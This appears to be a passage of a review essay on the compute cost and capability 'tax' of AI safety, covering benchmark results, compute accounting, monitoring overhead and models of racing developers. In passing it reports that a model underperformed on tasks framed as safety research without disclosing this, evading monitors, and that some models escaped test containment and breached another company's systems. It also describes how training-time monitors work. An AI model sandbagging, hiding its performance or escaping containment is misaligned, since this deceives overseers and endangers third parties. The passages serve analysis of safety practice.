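$$\Delta s = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

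with both terms computed under the starting model. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. Suppose instead that a model reasons carefully half the time and is then always safe, and takes risks the other half and is safe 80% of the time. If training triples the relative weight of the risky half, overall safety falls from 90% to 85%. The proof treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so habits learned on mathematics can carry over to harmful requests.

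### Testing claims of "no tax"

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent claim, that its method for adding safety to capable models effectively eliminates the safety tax. GPT-4o gives each response four scores, for recognising the danger, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning and the answer consistent, and offering useful advice. The training also includes mathematics and code, and a gradient projection removes the part of the safety update that conflicts with reasoning. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average safety rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while average capability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8.

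No competing method in that comparison did better on either average. A single point can show that one model beats another on both axes, but not how much capability is lost for a given gain in safety. Sun and colleagues varied the weights among the safety scores but never the weight of safety against capability. The comparison also changes when refusals of harmless prompts are included as a third axis. The next table shows these refusals alongside safety on two sets of harmful requests and attacks. Many of the harmless prompts superficially resemble harmful ones.

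| 7-billion-parameter model | Safe responses | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| STAR-1 | 94.3% | 35.0% |
| SAVeR² | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts in training | 96.1% | 22.3% |

The headline safety and capability scores match the third row, so the model with almost no measured loss of capability refuses nearly half of these harmless prompts. The version in the last row looks much more useful and beats STAR-1 in both columns.

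Averaging capability scores can also hide a loss. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 56 of 166 problems after training, down from 66. Small gains on other tests offset less than half of this loss, but the average over five tests fell by only 0.7 points. The model's AIME24 score stayed at 17 out of 30, but such a score has a standard error of about 9 points, so a sizeable loss could go unnoticed. Its MATH-500 score started at 92.8%, which left little room for it to move. Such saturation is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. To measure a one-point loss to within a point either way, a developer would need about 17,500 independent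 questions per model at this level of accuracy, or fewer if both models answer the same questions.

Comparing the trained model with its starting point can understate the safety tax, because SAVeR² also trains on reasoning problems. If spending the same compute on reasoning alone would have raised capability from 65.5 to a hypothetical 68, the safety tax would be 3.2 points, not 0.7. Sun and colleagues use this reasoning-only baseline to derive their projection, but in their results they compare the final model with the original. A fair test needs a control run with equal compute and no safety objective.

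There is even less evidence from large models. Sun and colleagues applied SAVeR² to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 using 1,024 processors, a much larger scale than in the other studies here. The only capability score they compare is MMLU, which fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Mathematics and programming scores would have been more informative for a reasoning model.

Results may not carry over between models either. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 200 steps of reinforcement learning improved safety while maintaining or improving general ability. When Sun and colleagues ran AlphaAlign on DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, average capability fell by 5.6 points at 7 billion parameters and 9.0 points at 14 billion. As competitors, Sun and colleagues may have tuned the method less well than its developers did, but a 9-point loss is hard to reconcile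 with a general claim of no trade-off.

Finally, "safety" in all these studies mostly means refusing harmful requests. A model can learn to recognise such requests without changing how it solves equations. Training an agent not to deceive its user or exceed its permissions might interfere more with how it does its tasks, and none of these studies measures any resulting loss of capability.

### How much of the tax should shrink with scale

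Young's geometric theory tries to predict the tax before any safety training. The earlier version had one capability direction, and the full theory has many, which together span a capability subspace. The tax rate τ is the share of the safety direction that lies inside that subspace:

$$\tau = \lVert P_C \, v \rVert^2$$

Here *v* is the safety direction, with length 1, and *P* projects it onto the capability subspace *C*. If training must leave every capability unchanged, the largest possible safety gain is *B*√(1−τ), where *B* is the limit on how far training can shift the model's activations. The developer can still get 95% of the full safety gain when τ is 0.1, and 50% when τ is 0.75.

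The name "tax rate" is slightly misleading because τ measures the size of the overlap but not its sign. For a single capability, τ is 0.25 whether its angle to safety is 60 or 120 degrees, although the two conflict only at 120 degrees.

Young splits the overlap into two parts, roughly

$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation and *m*′ is the number of capabilities that have no real connection with safety. These still overlap with it a little, because a model has to pack more features into its activations than there are dimensions. Two random directions in *d* dimensions have a squared cosine of 1/*d* on average. With 100 unrelated capabilities, this part is 2.4% at 4,096 dimensions and 0.6% at 16,384. It shrinks with scale unless the number of capabilities grows as fast as the width of the model.

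The other part, τ₀, comes from the tasks themselves and remains however large the model is. Young's example is persuasive writing, which depends on modelling a reader's beliefs and anticipating objections. Manipulation needs the same skills, so using a larger model would not separate it from persuasive writing.

The part that shrinks is already small in these figures, so it seems unlikely to explain a loss as large as the 31 points from DirectRefusal. A bad training method is a more likely explanation. When Xie and colleagues had a smaller version of the same model rewrite the DirectRefusal examples, most of the capability loss disappeared. Young's theory describes the frontier but does not predict how far below it a particular method will fall.

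Young also proves that holding a capability fixed can improve the trade-off between two safety objectives if one tends to raise the capability and the other to lower it. This improvement is relative, because the proof measures each gain as a share of the largest gain possible with the capability fixed. The constraint can't make new outcomes possible, but it may not reduce the safety gains either. For example, if two independent safety directions have cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 with the capability, the largest equal gain in both is 71% of *B* with or without the constraint.

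Young reports no experiments. He shows that the theory is consistent with earlier findings, such as the small capability losses from safety updates confined to a few directions, but doesn't count these as evidence because many other models would fit them too. He proposes measuring the overlap for each task across a family of models of different sizes, to see whether it keeps falling or levels off as the models get larger. The benchmark losses that Sun and colleagues report allow only a rough check. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered average capability by 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.0 at 7 billion and 4.7 at 14 billion, while the losses from GRPO were 1.7, 3.8 and 0.9. Neither method's losses shrink steadily with size, but this doesn't refute the theory, because benchmark losses also depend on the training method.

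The theory also holds only for small changes to the model, and it describes average behaviour across prompts. Young expects the tax for resisting deliberate attacks to be higher.

### Reward density along a whole frontier

None of the studies reviewed here varies reward density while tracing a whole frontier between safety and capability. Jia and colleagues used token-level rewards but did not compare them with sparse ones. Dai and colleagues tried seven safety weights in *Safe RLHF*, all with the same kind of reward. The EOPSA experiments changed which tokens the model trained on, but not the balance between safety and capability. These studies therefore don't show whether a denser reward would raise the frontier, flatten it, or only get a model to the same frontier sooner. Constrained optimisation theory suggests the last of these, if the denser reward encodes the same objective.

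The missing experiment would not be large. Three levels of density, five safety weights and five seeds make 75 runs for each model. Runs in Singh and colleagues' study of dense rewards in mathematics averaged about 0.9 GPU-hours, so 75 would take about 66 GPU-hours. The safety experiment would need more compute, because a language model has to grade the responses and the developer needs control runs without a safety objective. At five times the compute, the total would be about 330 GPU-hours, less than the roughly 440 that Wen and colleagues used to train one model with COPSD.

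## Counting a developer's compute for safety

The safety fine-tuning runs described so far took little compute, from about 1.3 GPU-hours for DirectRefusal to roughly 440 for COPSD. A company that develops frontier models also has to test for unsafe behaviour, search for better safety methods, monitor its training runs and check customers' conversations with the model. It sometimes has to delay a run until the safeguards are ready. Denser or better-targeted rewards mainly reduce the compute for safety training, which may be one of the smaller parts of this work.

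### Safety training and evaluation

Safety training includes the rollouts on safety prompts, the graders or teacher passes that score them, and the updates. The methods covered so far act directly on these.

However, safety training is becoming harder to separate from the rest of a run. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now applies its main alignment techniques across more stages of reinforcement learning on its most capable models. One technique is to improve reward models so that they detect unsafe behaviour across many tasks. When such a reward model scores an ordinary coding rollout, the developer uses extra compute for the grading but not for another rollout. A method that needs fewer rollouts therefore saves compute on coding and safety together.

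Evaluation takes more compute as a model gets safer, because rarer failures take more tests to measure. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, since a higher rate would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure, ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000, and ruling out 0.001% takes about 300,000.

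OpenAI now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training", which presumably means testing more than the finished model. Ten rounds of 3,000 tests would take 30,000 rollouts, far fewer than the five million DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, but ten rounds of 300,000 would take three million. Developers can run fewer tests if they choose prompts that provoke failures, although the results won't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

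### The fixed cost of finding a method

A developer usually tries many methods or datasets before settling on one, and the search can take far more compute than the final training. Chen and colleagues tested more than 50 datasets in an automated search for alignment data. If every trial took the same compute, training on the chosen dataset would account for about 2% of the total.

More efficient training reduces the compute used to train models during the search, but not the compute used to test them. Suppose each trial takes one unit of compute to train the model and one to test it. Fifty trials then take 100 units. If training becomes five times as efficient, they take 60, because the testing still takes 50.

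The agents that run the search also use compute. Chen and colleagues' search lasted about 60 hours, and another company's usage figures allow a rough estimate of its cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI inference a day, at customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. At those rates, 60 hours of agent work would cost $1,500 to $17,500, before any training or testing of the candidate models. If each of the ten failures that the agents reduced in small models needed a search of the same length, the agents' inference would cost $15,000 to $175,000. This could easily be too low, since an automated search may run many more agents at once than a single researcher does.

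Even the top of that range is modest for a frontier developer, and the compute needed doesn't grow with the size of the model that benefits. Chen and colleagues' methods carried over from small models to larger ones, so a developer can search on small models, where each trial takes little compute, and spread the total over several later models.

The estimate assumes that the agents work as well on safety as on other work, but OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did not. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the task description presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it presented the work as capabilities research. If every attempt uses the same amount of compute, a completed item takes about 10 attempts under the safety description and 6.25 under the capabilities description, so safety research needs about 60%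 more compute per completed item. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so the extra compute came with the newer model rather than the tasks.

The true overhead is probably higher than 60%, because Astra didn't report that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it. A developer who knows this has to check the results of automated safety research more carefully, for example by repeating some of it with a neutral description. Otherwise, the developer may drop a good method because an agent implemented it badly. That loss is hard to quantify, but it could be worse than having to run extra attempts.

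### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that AI companies report how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of its own allocation. Safety work accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

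This figure is a share of Anthropic's research and development compute, not of its total compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an imaginary AI company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, and 4% for classifiers that look for misuse, while the rest serves customers or sits idle. That other research is 5.9% of all research compute, very close to Anthropic's figure, but only 4% of the total. The misuse classifiers use another 4% of the total, which a share of research compute leaves out.

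The estimate also depends on how Anthropic separates safety work from capabilities work, because much research serves both. A better grader for coding tasks, for example, stops a model from cheating and also makes it a better programmer. If such mixed work took 4% of research compute, a 6% safety share would rise to 10% if the mixed work were moved into safety, or fall to 2% if it were moved out. The estimate also covers only a single week, which is a short sample. If safety work stayed constant, a new training run that increased research compute by 40% would lower the share from 6% to 4.3%.

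Anthropic warns against treating the share as a measure of effort. Safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, the company said, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). A team of fifty people who read transcripts and design tests might barely add to the figure. Conversely, a less efficient method of safety training would raise the share without making any model safer.

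### Monitoring during training

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the share varies a lot between workloads. A few weeks earlier, some of its models had escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, OpenAI found that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking capabilities, and it later extended the monitoring to all of Astra's inference with tools. The requirements don't cover work without tools or the compute for updating a model's weights, since updating weights isn't inference.

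The overhead as a share of all compute is therefore

$$\text{overhead} = 0.20 \times m$$

where *m* is the monitored share of the company's compute. If OpenAI monitored half of its compute, the overhead would be 10% of the total. (Counting the monitoring itself in the total makes it 10 units out of 110, or 9.1%.) At a tenth, it would be 2%. OpenAI has not disclosed *m*, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead as a fifth of a computing cluster, but that is too high even for a cluster that does nothing but monitored inference. Such a cluster would spend 20 units on monitoring for every 100 it monitored, or a sixth of its capacity.

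Most of the 20% may come from a small part of the activity. Small classifiers read the model's internal activations at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. As an invented example, suppose the classifiers add 2% and flag 3% of the activity, and an investigator uses six times as much compute as the activity it examines. The total is 2% + 3% × 6 = 20%. Halving the number of flags would reduce the total to 11%, while halving the classifiers' compute would reduce it only to 19%.

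People do little of the routine checking, at least at Anthropic. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, according to IT之家, and pass only the 50 or so highest-priority ones to human reviewers. But OpenAI's system pages the safety, security and research teams whenever it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

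Dense rewards also differ in how much monitoring they require. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, continuations for the Monte-Carlo reward made up 91% of generated tokens. If an agent with tools generated these continuations, the developer would have to monitor about eleven times as many tokens as in the rollouts alone. A teacher that only scores existing text generates no tokens and takes no actions, so it should add little or nothing to the monitoring. This is another advantage of on-policy distillation for training agents, and a comparison of training compute alone would not include it.

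### Safeguards once customers use the model

Over a popular model's lifetime, safeguards can use more compute than safety training did, even at the 1% overhead of Anthropic's newer classifiers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another method with low overhead. After each response, the system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the conversation and state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it.

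Self-assessment takes little compute because the model has already processed the conversation and kept the intermediate results in memory. Suppose a conversation is 10,000 tokens long, the instruction takes 100 tokens and the assessment 50. A separate classifier of the same size would have to process all 10,000 tokens, while self-assessment processes 150. A classifier one-twentieth the size would need as much compute as the main model uses for 500 tokens, which is still more than three times what self-assessment needs. But self-assessment runs after every response. If the conversation had 20 responses, the assessments would add up to 3,000 tokens, and running the small classifier once on the whole conversation at the end would take less compute.

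At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5's self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of those it rated high priority. A million harmless conversations would still produce about 10,000 false alarms, so the developer needs a further stage of checking. Zhang and colleagues use self-assessment in addition to other safeguards, so its compute adds to theirs.

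They also expect the assessments to improve as the models do, because each model assesses its own conversations. More efficient capability training could then make this safeguard more accurate without any work on safety. Better safety training helps much less here, because even if a model refuses every harmful request it recognises, the developer still has to scan all the traffic to find the ones it doesn't.

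### Delay

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, as it tested the security of its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller runs went ahead to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI paused training again in September after another model escaped from a restricted environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

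GPU-hours are a poor measure of delay. If a run would have used 10,000 GPUs, pausing it for two weeks frees 3.36 million GPU-hours, but the company loses that compute only if the chips sit idle. OpenAI gave much of the compute it withdrew from Astra to other models. The main loss is time, since two weeks is about 8% of a six-month development cycle. A company whose competitors keep training may care more about that delay than about the 20% for monitoring.

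Better training signals could shorten some delays. If a developer is waiting for evidence that a model behaves well, a method that produces it in fewer steps saves days as well as compute. But much of OpenAI's delay came from moving work into more secure environments, which better training signals would not speed up.

### An invented account

The table combines these items for an imaginary developer with 100 units of compute, 80 for research and development and 20 for serving customers. It uses Anthropic's 6% for safety work (4.8 of the 80 units, split arbitrarily between training, evaluation and research), OpenAI's 20% for monitoring, applied to 30 units of rollouts by agents with tools, and the 1% overhead of Anthropic's classifiers. The safety prompts involve no tools. Monitoring and safeguards are added to the 100 units.

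| Item | Starting point | Safety training five times as efficient | A third fewer rollouts in all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Evaluation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Safety research | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Monitoring during training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Safeguards in use | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 11.0 | 10.2 | 8.7 |

Making safety training five times as efficient lowers the total by only 7%. Reducing all rollouts by a third, which is a shared gain, lowers it by 21%, mostly because there is less to monitor. Monitoring still adds 20% to every rollout, though, so it uses as much compute relative to the training it covers as it did before.

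The middle column probably understates the benefit, because faster safety training also speeds up research. If half of the research compute goes to trial training runs, research compute falls from 2.5 units to 1.5. That saves 1 unit, compared with 0.8 units from safety training itself. None of the columns includes the safety tax or the cost of delay.

### What a figure for safety training alone would need

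Neither Anthropic's 6% nor OpenAI's 20% measures compute for safety training alone. The closest published figure from a major developer may still be the 64.9 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI used to fine-tune InstructGPT, though most of that compute went to teaching the model to follow instructions.

Compute for safety is hard to count partly because safety and capability training can share rollouts, as when a developer adds a reward for secure code to a coding agent's training. Suppose the rollouts, updates and tests of the code use 100 units of compute, and the security grader uses 5. The security objective adds 5 units to the run, but splitting the shared compute equally between the two objectives would assign it 55, and a separate security run might have taken 105. The 5 units are what matter to a developer deciding whether to add the objective. Developers who publish a figure would have to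 specify which of these they are reporting.

A full count of a developer's compute for safety would have to include the compute used to train graders, the compute spent on failed runs and discarded rollouts, and the compute used to monitor any rollouts that the safety objective added. Labels and staff time would need to be listed separately, in money or hours. The count should also report the level of safety reached and any loss of capability that the developer later made up with more training.

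Current proposals for reporting compute would provide some of this. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies publish regular, audited accounts that separate compute for AI research, safety research and customer use. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log the GPU-hours, code and datasets behind every research workload, convert different chips to a common unit, and describe a random sample of the projects it doesn't count as capabilities work.

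However, these proposals aim to verify a slowdown in AI progress, so they classify work in a way that hides how much compute goes to safety training. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather overcount capabilities work than undercount it, since a company could otherwise relabel its research to avoid a limit. Under either rule, the capabilities total would probably include the secure-code grader along with the run it belongs to.

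The logs could still help if they recorded each grader and set of safety prompts separately. The developer would also need a control run without the safety objective to measure how much the objective reduced capability. Repeating a frontier run would take far more compute than the safety training itself, so the developer would have to use a smaller model for the comparison.

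## How a lower cost of safety changes a developer's decisions

A developer who needs less compute for safety training can do more of it or use the saved compute to build a more capable model sooner. The choice depends on what the developer gains from safety and what its competitors are doing.

### Adoption and spending

Lowering the cost of a safety measure should lead more developers to adopt it. A developer adopts a measure when its private benefit exceeds its cost, which includes lost capability and delay as well as compute. If a better training method cuts that cost from 10 units to 2, the decision changes only for developers whose benefit lies between 2 and 10. A developer whose benefit is 5 now adopts the measure. One whose benefit is 1 still doesn't, and one whose benefit is 12 had already adopted it and saves 8 units.

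A developer's private benefit from a safety measure can be much smaller than the total benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the potential harms fall on third parties. If the measure in the example also spared outsiders 50 units of harm, a developer whose private benefit is 1 would still turn it down at a cost of 2.

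Many decisions about safety are about how much to do, not whether to do it. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly the amount responds to the price. If the elasticity is a constant ε and the price falls from *P*₀ to *P*₁, total spending changes by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{P_1}{P_0}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

The table shows the effect of an 80% fall in the price of safety training.

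| Elasticity | Amount of safety training | Spending on safety training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 20% of the old level |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as much | 45% |
| 1 | 5 times as much | 100% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as much | 224% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the developer does more than twice as much safety training but spends less than half as much on it. A figure like Anthropic's 6% could therefore fall whether a developer is doing more safety work or less.

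There seems to be no published estimate of this elasticity for safety training. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), cites short-run estimates just above one for language-model tokens in general. But people who buy tokens receive the benefit themselves, which is much less true of developers who pay for safety.

### A race in which safety costs speed

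Safety can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage even when it takes little compute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, drawn at random, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity *e*, which is 0 if they don't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

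If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ. Winning is worth *es* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team also adds δ to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its safety level alone, these effects balance:

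$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

Teams choose full safety if this is more than 1. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues didn't vary the cost of safety directly, but it is easy to add. If each unit of safety costs *k* units of speed instead of one, the same steps give *s* = μ/(*ken*). Halving *k* for the five teams doubles their safety level to 0.4, and cutting it by 80% brings them to full safety. (A shared efficiency gain that shrank μ and *k* in the same proportion would change nothing.)

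Lowering the cost of safety works this well in the model partly because each team's capability is fixed and adds no danger of its own. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that a team uses the saving to build something more powerful and more dangerous.

### When developers use the gain to move faster

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes results from a model of the trade-off between safety and performance by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. If a breakthrough makes every AI system safer at its current level of performance, developers can push performance further before the risk becomes unacceptable to them, much as drivers with seatbelts may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Seatbelts usually keep some of their benefit, but competition between AI companies can erode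 all of the breakthrough's safety benefit. In a rare case that depends on restrictive assumptions, total risk even rises.

Whether a lower cost of safety reduces risk depends on whether developers can still gain performance by taking more risk. Developers who care little about safety may already be at a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. They can't use a safety improvement to go faster, so it reduces risk. More careful developers are below the boundary and can still speed up. For them, small improvements may not increase total safety, which rises only once the cost of safety falls far enough for them to reach the boundary. Oddly, then, a modest advance helps most when developers are careless. This result assumes that the advance doesn't move the boundary itself, which is doubtful for a denser reward that also improves capability training.

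Cheaper compute for every purpose can also lower safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assumed that developers divide the compute they buy between performance *p* and safety *s*, where *s* is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here *X* is the compute for each purpose, *A* and *B* measure productivity, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Multiplying both amounts of compute by *c* multiplies *s* by *c* to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with 4 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster, an 80% chance. If compute for both purposes then grows fivefold, that chance falls to 73% if θ is 1.5 and rises to 86% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed what competing developers would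 choose. For identical developers, they found that cheaper compute lowers safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

That result is about shared gains. A gain in safety training alone would raise *A*, and none of the paper's four main results covers that case. The paper also studies cheaper compute for a single developer, which resembles an efficiency method that one company keeps secret. Unless θ is low, a small advantage reduces safety. A very large advantage makes a safe outcome almost certain, because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about its competitors and can be careful.

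Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* is more hopeful about shared gains. It argues that capability research increases the safety budget of a reasonable developer in a hurry if extra usefulness has diminishing returns, because a developer with a very useful model loses less by giving up some usefulness for safety. Jensen and colleagues would reach the opposite conclusion if safety became much harder as performance rose, so the disagreement depends on how quickly that difficulty grows, which could be measured.

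### How much of a safety gain competition takes back

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies risk compensation. It models three labs racing through the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to devote to capability research. Faster research leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. But the first lab to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize.

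Each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, while it keeps the improvement in its odds of winning. A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if the delay lowers total hazard by at least 0.083. If the three labs decided together, they would accept it for 0.0025. (A hazard of 0.083 is a catastrophe risk of about 8%.)

Gan sets the starting risk of catastrophe at 75%, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs did not speed up, the risk would fall to 63%. In Gan's model, however, the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, and the risk falls only to 66%. For productivity gains of 25% to 100%, this acceleration cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. Most of the reduction therefore remains, although Trager and colleagues show that a total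 loss is possible. Gan also fixes each lab's safety research at 5% of compute, and labs that were free to cut that share might lose more of the reduction.

Faster safety progress can also slow a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and continuously adjust their speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed. If that speed is higher, the firms can sustain restraint under a wider range of conditions, because waiting for safety to catch up takes less time. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capability.

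In the same model, lowering the danger at a given distance past the threshold makes racing easier to sustain, because the firms have less to fear from it. A new safety method favours restraint if it mainly shortens the wait for adequate safeguards, but favours racing if it mainly makes inadequate safeguards less dangerous.

These results are all theoretical and depend on assumptions about how the race works, but there is some behavioural evidence that competition matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Although the participants were playing a game rather than running a company, the result suggests that a developer who has fallen behind may be the most tempted to trade a safety gain for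 speed.

### Customers, liability and regulators

How much a developer itself gains from safety depends on regulation, customers and insurance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI with the pharmaceutical industry, where regulators require extensive tests before a company can sell a drug. Patients and doctors also prefer medicines with a proven safety record, and insurance adds incentives. AI developers had few of these incentives in 2025, and their customers struggled to judge how safe a system was.

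Some AI products already face similar pressure. Jensen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In their model, this corresponds to a low or even negative θ, so cheaper compute raises safety. But customers can probably reward only the kinds of safety they notice. They will notice an agent that deletes their files, but not a slightly higher chance that the same model helps a stranger build a weapon.

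Liability could cover some of the remaining harms. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump and others expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to push companies to make safe products. It also describes strong financial pressure in the other direction. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations that depend on their models steadily improving.

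Lower costs and stronger incentives work best together. If liability adds 3 units to the benefit of the developer who started with 1, the total of 4 still doesn't justify a measure that costs 10, but it does once the cost falls to 2.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether a regulator should take extra compute for safety from serving customers or from capability research. Gan models one lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab finishes the same period of rapid progress in 18 months, again with a 75% risk of catastrophe.

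The regulator wants the lowest possible risk, but customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during those 18 months, and no capability may arrive more than a year late. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest grows with the square root of the share of compute dedicated to safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

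If customers pay for everything, the safety share can rise to 14.8%, which cuts the risk from 75% to 58%. If the lab does most of the safety work early, the risk falls to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger.

Compute taken from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than the same amount taken from customers, because slower progress also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. But it delays better models and the day when the lab can stop capability research and give that compute to customers. The table compares the two sources when the 14.8% share already comes from customers' compute. Losses are in Gan's units of customer services.

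| Source of extra safety compute | Cost per unit | Hazard removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute later | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can't use any of it | 37.1 | 0.111 |

The lab should take compute for safety from customers rather than capability research if customers can use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute once the period ends. Otherwise, it should take compute from both.

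The answer depends on how much compute capability research uses at the start. If its share is above 64%, slowing it causes so little delay that it becomes the better source of compute for safety, however much compute customers can use. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research, although the 73% also includes free users and Anthropic's internal use.

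More productive safety research strengthens the case for slowing capability research. Cutting productivity to a tenth of the baseline lowers the threshold from 63.5% to 38.2%, because a lab that slows down then learns little from the extra time and spends longer exposed to danger. Doubling the baseline productivity raises the threshold only to 65.2%.

These results describe what a regulator should want. The lab in the model has no goals of its own, while a real lab would also value its lead over competitors. The model measures customer services with an index rather than revenue, so it doesn't show who would pay for safety. The hazard figures are assumptions, but the 63.5% threshold stays the same if the starting risk is 25%.

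### Where OpenAI's compute went

Data on how a developer moves compute after a safety restriction are rare, but OpenAI published some on September 6, 2026. The company had restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of its possible hacking capabilities. In the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analysed, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the restriction, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

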